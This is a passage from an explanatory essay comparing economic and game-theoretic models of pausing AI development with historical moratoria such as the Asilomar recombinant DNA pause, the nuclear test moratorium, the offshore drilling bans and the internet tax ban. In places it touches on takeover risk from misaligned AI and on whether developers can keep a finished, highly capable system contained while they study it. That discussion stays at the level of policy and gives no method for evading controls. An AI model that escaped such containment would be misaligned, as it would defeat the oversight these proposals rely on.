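At that budget, safety acceleration provides almost all of the available benefit. The balance changes as the budget grows, because each further cut in service hurts customers more. Once they are giving up about a third of their service, taking computing power from capability research is the smaller sacrifice. The per-year comparison assumes that each option requires a fixed sacrifice, but here the option that requires less depends on how much safety research developers are already doing.

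Gan recommends spending early because knowledge gained then reduces more of the remaining hazard, and because customers value computing power more as models improve. Some models of economic growth lead to the opposite advice, with societies spending more on safety as they become richer. Gan attributes the difference partly to the assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period, and acknowledges that fast-rising research productivity could overturn the result. The case for early spending would also be weaker if much of the knowledge became obsolete, for the same reason the case for an early pause would be.

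### The case for pausing late

Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figures, but the project itself prefers to slow down late. It argues that going too fast is most dangerous near the end, and it agrees with Larsen and colleagues that time is worth more once AI systems can help with the work. It objects to fixed limits on computing power for research partly because most of the delay they cause comes while AI is still fairly weak.

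Bostrom reaches a similar view with a formal model. In this paper he sets aside future generations and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, assuming that a successful launch would cure ageing and a failed one would kill everyone. In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, so launching immediately would raise their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction were above 97 percent.

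They might still do better by waiting for safety research. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and let r be the rate at which research reduces it. With a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. Take a starting risk of 50 percent. If research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the formula favours launching at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it removes 10 percent a year, the best wait is about nine years. At 50 percent a year it is about four years, and at 90 percent less than two, since the work is soon done.

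Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety progresses at a constant rate. Before advanced AI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once developers have built the advanced system, researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a gradual slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years after building the system but before deploying it widely. Some versions also favour building the system sooner.

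The first half of that advice depends heavily on whose interests count. Hurrying is attractive because people die every year while the world waits, which matters much less to someone mainly concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found even very long delays can be best from that perspective if they lower existential risk.

The second half depends on when a system becomes dangerous. Neither Bostrom's model nor Gan's baseline has a term for obsolescence, yet Gan's baseline favours pausing at the start. Gan also finds that tripled productivity is not enough to change this if knowledge lasts. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when developers launch it, so holding back a finished system adds no AI risk. Gan's model treats a finished system as dangerous as soon as it exists. At the end of the full-speed path, its state hazard is 0.60 a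 month, so a one-month pause at that point would carry a risk of over 40 percent, even if all computing power went to safety.

The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends on whether developers can keep a highly capable system contained while they study it. If they can, Bostrom's timing is better, and obsolescence strengthens his case because findings about the finished system don't have to carry over to another one before launch. For example, in his version with safety tests, researchers repeatedly test the system as they improve it, and the best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Each test result is useful only for that system, but it needs to stay valid only until the launch decision. If developers can't contain the system, they need to have learned enough beforehand, so it becomes critical that earlier findings still apply.

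Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and in several of his examples researchers would learn less from it. Companies might put their effort into paperwork that doesn't address the real risks, or an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes that are less competent at alignment. AI companies might also react to the campaign for a pause by sidelining safety researchers and cutting their resources. (He adds that a failed campaign could instead help safety research if governments fund it as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.) In Gan's formula, these harms all reduce m, and a pause with a low enough m isn't worth the exposure.

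### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs to Gan's scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which describes itself as highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and which spent less than a week developing its proposals. Its 75 percent estimate is also high compared with others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

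A lower starting risk does not change the best time to pause, because it reduces the hazard ahead and the hazard of waiting by the same proportion. The pause that reduces a 75 percent risk at full speed to 15 percent would reduce a 25 percent risk to about 3 percent.

Much more depends on the unmeasured productivity of safety research. With a quarter of the fitted productivity, a pause devoted to safety lowers the risk by 20.8 points instead of 54.8. The retention rate is equally uncertain, since Gan had no data for it and chose one half to illustrate the effect of losing knowledge. Gan also applies a single rate to all knowledge, although a general method may remain useful after changes that make a test for one model useless.

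In the baseline, Gan also assumes that danger ends when AI reaches the top of the capability range, perhaps because an AI that is still under control at that point could help align its successors. In another version, the last model remains dangerous after the takeoff period. The benefit of a pause devoted to safety hardly changes, rising from 54.8 to 55.5 points. However, a rule that makes developers use older models for AI research, which mostly slows the final stages, now lowers the risk by 29.8 points instead of 6.8. Safety knowledge gained near the end is more valuable in this version because it can still reduce the danger that remains. This version holds capability at its final level, so it omits the harder case in which AI keeps improving and safety knowledge keeps going out of date.

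None of these models appears to have passed peer review. Both of Gan's papers are preprints that name no journal. Gan used AI software to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output personally. Bostrom's model is in version 1.0 of a working paper, and Binder's is in a forum post. A few lines of arithmetic with Gan's inputs reproduce the main results, the falls from 75 to 40 percent and from 75 to 15 percent, so the doubts are mostly about the inputs.

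## Models of how long restraint holds and how much delay survives

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that after the pause that lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, developers resume where they left off, at their previous speed. That assumption is favorable to the pause, since computing power would probably keep growing in the meantime. How much delay survives depends on how fast computing power grows and on whether rival countries and companies keep to the pause.

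### Catch-up when computing power keeps growing

The paper's equation for AI progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K),

where F is capability, K is a developer's total computing power, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) reflects the help that stronger models give researchers. K doubles every six months. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed of progress, so research capacity doubles once a year. On the 18-month full-speed path, developers put half of their computing power into capability research.

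Suppose they pause for the first 12 months and then return to full effort. (The calculation that follows is not one of Gan's results, but it uses only Gan's equation and inputs.) The amount of research done between two dates is proportional to the growth in 2^(t/12), with t in months, so the full-speed path takes 2^1.5 − 1 units of research. By the end of the pause 2^(t/12) has already reached 2, and developers finish in the month T for which

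2^(T/12) = 2 + 2^1.5 − 1.

This gives a T of about 23.2 months. Development takes 11.2 months instead of 18, and only 5.2 months of the 12-month delay survive. Catch-up removes 56 percent of the delay, close to the half that Christiano guessed, though here the figure follows from an assumption about computing power. The same calculation for other pauses gives:

| Length of pause (months) | Development time after restart (months) | Surviving delay (months) | Share of the pause that survives |
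|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 39% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 44% |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 52% |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 60% |
| 60 | 1.0 | 43.0 | 72% |

Short pauses lose the largest share of their delay because developers can never make up more than the 18 months that development would have taken anyway, and that limit matters more as the pause gets longer. More of the delay also survives if the pause starts later, since less research is left to speed up. A 12-month pause that starts in month 12 leaves a delay of 9.3 months.

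The last row of the table is also alarming, because AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in one month. By then, five years have passed and computing power has grown about a thousandfold. Gan's step hazard adds no extra risk for this speed, which is hard to believe because people would have only weeks to notice that something had gone wrong.

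Companies also probably wouldn't keep buying chips at the old rate if they couldn't train stronger models on them. Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed but acknowledges that restraint could change the incentive to invest. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, and development still took 18 months at full speed, 7.6 months of a 12-month delay would survive.

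Catch-up after a pause can erase most of the delay but leave most of the safety knowledge gained. If safety research continues at its usual rate, a pause that still delays completion by 5.2 months after catch-up leaves developers with 0.45 extra units of S, the stock of safety knowledge, when they finish. If they instead move the idle computing power into safety research during the pause, they gain 2.23 units before they restart. Faster development after the restart then reduces this gain by 0.58 units, to 1.65. The first pause reduces the hazard of the final model to 64 percent of what it would have been, and the second reduces it to 19 percent. Catch-up erases more than half of the delay in both cases, but only about a quarter of the knowledge gained in the second.

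A regulator could also prevent the catch-up. After a year's pause, computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it does the work that half did before. If a rule limited capability research to an eighth of computing power, developers would follow the original path exactly one year late, and the whole delay would survive. But the restrictions would have to last through the 12 months of pause and the 18 months of development, which gives a new government or an impatient industry two and a half years to overturn them.

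### How long a leading country can wait

So far every developer has paused. If one country pauses alone, its rivals keep going, and its government is likely to end the pause before they overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long that takes. The follower in the model is six months behind and advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a, and by copying the leader it closes a fraction δ of the capability gap each month. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, and a stays constant, the follower draws level after

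T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

Copying slows as the follower runs out of things to copy, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. In Gan's scenario, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, whereas a follower relying only on its own research at a steady speed would take six.

That figure is another judgment from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the leader is four to eight months ahead and that the follower would take about a year to catch up. Gan worked backwards from these numbers to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from copying. The share is about 80 percent if the lead is six months, 94 percent if it is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight. Nobody has measured the real share. If it is lower than Gan assumes, a country that pauses alone has less than a year before the follower catches up.

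In the model, a pause within that year can still reduce the risk a lot. When both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the idle computing power for safety, the chance falls to 29 percent. If the follower pauses too, it falls to 27 percent, so the follower's participation makes little difference at this length, but it makes a longer pause possible. A mutual pause of two years lowers the chance to 7 percent, and one of three years lowers it to 2.3 percent.

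All of these results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping its programme. If the follower finishes anyway, the two-year mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent, compared with 99 percent in a race. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's and that the follower gains nothing from what the leader has learned. The follower is much less dangerous if its safety research is as productive as the leader's.

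Bostrom's case for pausing late also looks weaker when there is a rival. A ceiling on monthly risk makes a developer slow down mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. If only the leader adopts the ceiling, its own risk falls from 75 to 65 percent, but global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent because the follower has time to catch up and both countries then have highly dangerous systems.

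### Why an agreement can run out of time

A mutual pause keeps the capability gap fixed, but each side's computing power continues to grow, so a government that secretly breaks the agreement after two years can do research much faster than one that breaks it on the first day. In Gan's scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years. This catch-up time is the leader's window to respond, and it shrinks even while both countries comply.

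To find out when this would end an agreement, Gan assigns each country a value for every outcome. Survival is worth 1 and control over advanced AI is worth 4, and the countries expect to share control equally unless one breaks away. After allowing for the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other fails to respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Gan chose all the inputs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

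Suppose monitoring would uncover a breach at an average rate of m findings a month. Within a window of w months, inspectors catch the cheat with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its programme and both end up with 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

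| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and cooperation becomes worth less than that in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breach after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

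Cheaper monitoring makes cooperation last much longer. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. A cheat would then have too little time to catch up before everyone restarts, so the agreement could plausibly run its full term. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never begins. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

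Safety research can also extend the agreement. In one version, the treaty requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. This makes cooperation safer and raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is more worthwhile. The agreement then holds until month 25.5.

The catch-up formula converts these dates into delays in the arrival of dangerous AI (again a separate calculation from Gan's inputs). If the agreement collapses in month 18.9 and the leader returns to full speed, the leader finishes development 9.2 months later than it would have without a pause. A collapse in month 25.5 leaves a delay of 13.6 months, and a pause that lasts all 36 months leaves 21.6. The safety clause therefore adds 6.6 months of restraint and a little over four months of delay.

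The exact dates are not very reliable. The minimum monitoring in Gan's model only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a cheat still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted to keep a cheat's chance of success below one half would need 0.058 findings a month on the first day. That is slightly more than either country will pay for, so on these inputs the agreement would never start. It would also not start between close rivals, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

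The payoffs assume a lower risk of catastrophe than the rest of Gan's scenario. With the scenario's risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that no country would restart its programme in response to a breach, and a rival knows this. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75 percent, the pause is worth less and cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

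Gan also has to assume that being overtaken is a disaster for the leader, because this doesn't follow from the model of AI progress. In that model, a leader that waits the full three years while the follower cheats still completes development first, in month 39.6, because the follower's research is so much slower. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because one country could use it to coerce the other.

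In Gan's model, neither country would gain on any date by pausing while the other races, so mutual racing is always an equilibrium. Even when the response window is long enough for an agreement to hold, governments might not reach one. The model leaves out renewal and renegotiation, which could make cooperation easier. The finding that growing computing power shortens the response window is better supported than the timing of that change. It held when Gan tried more evenly matched rivals, unequal stakes and a different measure of a decisive lead, in every case where there was a window to shorten.

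### Companies in a race

Companies within one country face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins all three, but finishing early improves a company's odds of winning a large commercial prize. In the model, a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint profits would lengthen development from 18 to 69 months and reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

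The companies race because each compares its own gain from speed with only part of the harm. An extra month of delay is acceptable to a racing company if it reduces total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the total is 8.3 percent a month. The industry as a whole would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because someone wins the prize however fast the companies go. The 18-month race is an input, since Gan chose κ to produce it. The model does calculate the 69 months, but from the same assumptions about risk and safety productivity as the other models.

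One company acting alone achieves little. If it slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule would achieve. The effect on the deadline is even smaller. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the rivals finish in about 20 months, so the company's near-total halt delays arrival by two months. A joint promise to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

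A binding rule removes that temptation but can still end early. Suppose a government imposes the common rule and repeals it after three years. By then the companies have made little progress, but they have eight times the research capacity they started with, so they finish about three months after the repeal. The rule would have produced 51 months of delay had it stayed in place, but it produces only 21.

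More companies usually means less restraint. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Companies in that model decide only once, so it can explain why restraint fails to start but not how long it would last. Gan gives each additional company its own computing power and gets a similar result, with two companies taking almost 28 months to finish and four taking less than 15.

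Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint without a government. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and each can see what the other has done. Safety progresses at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. The firms risk disaster only when the most capable system exceeds the level that safety research can handle, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

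The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pace with safety permanently, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. In between, either is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. These conditions assume that the firms respond only to the current state of the race, but Fudenberg and Koh reach similar conclusions when firms can also punish past behaviour.

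Faster safety research can therefore make restraint last longer, as the safety clause did in Gan's treaty. With a constant danger of 0.3 beyond the safe level, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI, and the firms race. At nine tenths of that speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms have reason to hold back on their own.

Gan's model of companies gives the opposite result. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if no company changed speed. But the companies respond by putting 61 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish about a month sooner, so the risk falls only to 66 percent and they lose about a quarter of the safety gain.

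The models differ in what a company gets for holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stays within the safe level can still advance as fast as safety does, so better safety research reduces what it gives up by holding back. In Gan's model, better safety research mainly makes speed less dangerous. Real companies have both incentives. The incentive to hold back is likely to be stronger if the rules let developers advance as safety improves, and the incentive to go faster is likely to be stronger if nothing ties their speed to safety.

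The optimistic result has limits. When safety is far behind, the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model races forever, because waiting for safety would mean giving up too much. Restraint is therefore least likely to hold where the shortfall in safety research is largest. Secrecy can also undermine restraint, because a firm that can hide a new model for some months can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if this lag is short enough. At high levels, it can survive a lag of any length, although racing is then also an equilibrium again.

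These models assume that firms and governments calculate their interests perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave. Participants in a simple race game reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The first finding fits the idea that restraint can be reciprocal. The second suggests that whoever is losing would put the most strain on an agreement, though volunteers in a game have far less at stake than a company or a government.

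### Proposals for pauses of many years

Advocates of a long pause generally want it to last well beyond month 18.9. Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, is an example. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would take place only in audited facilities.

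A rough extension of Gan's equations to month 60 suggests that a five-year pause would be demanding. If computing power kept growing at the assumed rate, a follower near the end of the pause would need only about a month to catch up. Both countries would then keep paying for monitoring only if it cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. Plan A would pause at a higher level of capability than the one in Gan's example, so the real numbers would differ. Counting and auditing every chip might make monitoring cheap enough. Limiting the number of new chips would address the cause, since the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows.

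Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, aim for an even longer halt, potentially lasting decades, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. Their agreement has no fixed end date. Governments would lift the halt when certain conditions held, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. The halt would not expire before the research was finished, but governments would have to keep supporting it for an unknown length of time.

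Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The six-month estimate is half the time in Gan's scenario, where the follower slows down once it has less to copy.

Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Better algorithms would gradually weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could train a system as capable as the ban would allow today while staying below the monitoring threshold. A single invention could cause part of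 this drop at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is estimated to have reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. This is far more intrusive than counting chips, and the draft admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But it argues that a pause can't last for decades without the ban, because ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

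The draft allows existing chips to remain in use and factories to produce new ones under supervision, so that people can keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might let a country that abandons the agreement build superintelligence before others could stop it. They suggest that if governments instead dismantled the chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would leave much more time to respond than in Gan's model, but people would have to give up many current AI services. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version, which they say would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. They acknowledge that it may not last as long as necessary, and that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of someone else's secret project and the risk of ending the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

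## How long past moratoria, laws and treaties lasted

Scher and colleagues hope for a halt that could last decades, while cooperation in Gan's main example breaks down in less than two years. Past efforts to hold back other technologies give some idea of which is more realistic. The record is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that restraint usually collapses within a few years. Laws in particular tend to stay in force for a very long time.

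| What stopped | How long | Renewed? | What ended it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975, with US rules in June 1976 | No | Scientists agreed on safeguards | Federal guidelines, later relaxed |
| US, British and Soviet nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | Informally | The Soviet Union resumed testing | A partial test ban in 1963 |
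| US funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | No end date | The government adopted a review process | Case-by-case review |
| New oil and gas leases off much of the US coast | 1981 to 2008 | Every year | Congress let the ban lapse when oil was expensive | No new Atlantic or Pacific leases for over a decade |
| New state and local taxes on internet access in the US | Since 1998 | Several times | Still in force | A permanent ban in 2016 |

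### Pauses that ended when the rules were ready

In a July 1974 letter, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and to think carefully before attempting a third. They worried that bacteria carrying new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer viruses might escape from a laboratory. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes this as a temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, but the letter covered only those three kinds. Nobody could enforce the request, but scientists seem to have respected it.

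The pause lasted about seven months. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to each experiment's risk, and to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. One safeguard was weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which researchers then had to develop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Even so, AI Impacts notes that regulation of this research is still stricter than before the pause.

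The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH later exempted about half of them. While it lasted, the government commissioned a long analysis of risks and benefits, and an advisory board recommended extra review for the small share of studies that posed the most danger. The government resumed funding in December 2017 under a review process based on that advice.

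Both pauses lasted long enough for people to write the rules they were waiting for, so neither is an example of reversal. But the 1970s pause produced more knowledge, since it gave biologists a new containment method as well as a set of rules. The later pause mostly produced a procedure for deciding which experiments to fund, and people continued to dispute whether that procedure was strict enough. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a new policy.

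Neither pause faced much commercial pressure. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976, and the virus research depended heavily on public money, so the government could stop much of it by withholding funds. AI companies have private investors and products to sell, and they have far more to lose from a few months' delay than a university laboratory did in 1974.

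### Nuclear tests before and after 1963

The nuclear test moratorium is closer to the situation in Gan's models, because it involved rivals who each feared falling behind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, without inspections or a signed agreement to stop. The United States first offered to stop for a year, then extended the offer to the end of 1959. After that it declared itself free to resume but continued to hold off. France was not part of the arrangement and tested its first bomb in 1960.

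The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, after a 34-month pause, and two months later it set off the largest bomb ever tested. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. One version of Gan's model includes this kind of restart lag.

Yearly test counts are a crude measure of progress in weapons, but they suggest that most of the delay from the moratorium had gone within 16 months of the restart. All countries together carried out 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when the three powers were hurrying to finish before the moratorium. They carried out none in 1959, three in 1960 (all French), 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, for a total of 252 over the four years, or 63 a year. By the end of 1962, the moratorium had therefore prevented many tests if testing would otherwise have continued at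 the 1958 rate, but none if it would have continued at the 1957 rate.

The research done in the meantime lasted much better. Negotiators needed to know whether instruments could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the US government began funding a large seismology programme. The programme led to a worldwide network of more than a hundred standard stations, which later helped geologists show that the Earth's crust is made of moving plates. Detection research has continued ever since. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada for the stated purpose of improving the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

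The treaty that followed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It has no end date and is still in force after more than sixty years. But it did not ban underground testing, and both superpowers carried out hundreds of underground tests and continued to develop new warheads. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to delay better weapons. An AI law could also stay in force for decades and do little to delay dangerous systems if it restricted one way of building them but left a good substitute available.

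The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium. President Clinton extended it, and although the Senate refused in 1999 to approve a treaty banning all tests, the United States did not resume testing. This moratorium probably lasted much longer than the first partly because the Cold War had ended. The weapons laboratories also had less need to test because they learned to check old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The moratorium may not last. According to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*, a senior State Department official has argued that suspected secret Chinese tests justify American preparations to resume.

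### Bans that Congress had to renew

A temporary AI pause need not end on the date written into it, as the offshore drilling bans show. In 1981 Congress forbade the Interior Department to spend money on new oil and gas leases off parts of California. The ban was in a yearly spending bill, so Congress had to pass it again every year to keep it in force. It did so for more than 25 years, under presidents of both parties, and extended the ban to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts.

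Of the cases in the table, this one also faced the most commercial pressure to end the restraint, and that pressure eventually ended it. In the summer of 2008, oil rose above $140 a barrel and petrol above $4 a gallon. President Bush lifted a separate presidential ban in July, and Congress let its own ban lapse at the end of September.

Yet more than ten years after Congress lifted its ban in 2008, oil companies still had no new leases off either coast. The government planned a lease sale off Virginia but cancelled it after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. The delay therefore outlasted the ban, partly through luck, since nobody in 2008 could have foreseen the spill. The ban also did little to improve knowledge. Companies had little reason to explore areas they couldn't lease, so estimates of how much oil lay off the Atlantic coast still relied on old surveys.

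Congress also meant its ban on new internet access taxes to be temporary. In 1998 it barred states and cities from introducing them for three years while a commission studied how to tax online business. The commission failed to reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations. Congress renewed the ban anyway, let it lapse for about a year from late 2003, restored it, and kept extending it until making it permanent in 2016.

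AI Impacts gives a reason to expect this pattern. A group strong enough to win a temporary ban is usually still around when the ban comes up for renewal, and now has the advantage of defending the status quo. The ban may also have left the industry that opposed it with less money and influence. This last point does not apply to the ban on internet taxes, which restrained governments and which the industry wanted to continue. Industry would oppose a ban on training large AI models, as it opposed the drilling ban.

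Lists of cases like these are a poor guide to how often restraint lasts, because people remember dramatic collapses and famous successes and forget proposals that were quietly dropped. AI Impacts' earlier essay on slowing AI lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back, from human cloning to geoengineering. One example is a ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. The list shows that long restraint is possible even when many people die because of the delay. But it can't show how often attempts at restraint fail, because it was meant to collect the ones that had worked.

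### What happened after close votes

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided part of this problem by studying more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. For a group of states, he included every referendum whose result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, whether or not anyone remembers it. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) summarises the study.

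His method, a regression discontinuity design, compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. A measure with 50.5 percent of the vote has about as much support as one with 49.5 percent, and something as small as the weather on polling day could have changed either result. If the winners are in force much more often than the losers decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. A count of surviving laws wouldn't show this, since a popular law might have passed eventually anyway.

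Just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a hundred years after the vote, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. The gap was also above 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years. It narrows mostly in the first few decades, when supporters of a defeated measure try again and sometimes win. After that, the two groups change little.

This contradicts the claim that restraint is fragile, at least for ordinary laws. Freitas-Groff notes that charities campaigning for policy changes typically assume a victory adds about five years of the policy. His estimates suggest at least a hundred years on average, although he later said he could see using 50 to 100 to allow for complications. For AI, the first few years after the vote matter most. The gap between the shares of winning and losing measures in force is 100 percentage points on the day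 of the vote and still above 40 points twenty years later. A narrow win would therefore add more than four years of law on average over the ten years in the earlier deadline example, even allowing for the chance that the measure would have passed later.

A restraint policy has less lasting effect if it would have passed later anyway, just as safety research adds less if someone else would have done it. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, policies with more than 55 percent support have about a quarter less lasting effect than those with close votes, because they are more likely to pass eventually. Proposing a neglected policy in the first place can have a larger effect. He estimates the long-run effect of a successful campaign at around 60 percent, assuming that a first victory and a later one have the same effect.

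The result doesn't seem to come from trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal. Freitas-Groff scored each policy's importance and also used official forecasts of its effect on public budgets, and neither predicted how long its effects lasted. Dropping policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums outside the United States, though these cover shorter periods. He also mentions research on presidential executive orders that found an even lower rate of repeal. (That study doesn't tell us whether another president would have issued the same order, so it can't show how much difference the order made.)

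Freitas-Groff thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Referendums happen when interest in an issue is unusually high, and interest then falls back towards normal. Opponents may still dislike the law, but they are busy with other things. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) had proposed a different mechanism, in which a policy encourages its beneficiaries to take actions that make them value it more. For example, a farmer who invests in a subsidised crop will fight harder to keep the subsidy. Freitas-Groff found no evidence of this mechanism, although the internet tax ban may be an exception, since providers and customers planned around it.

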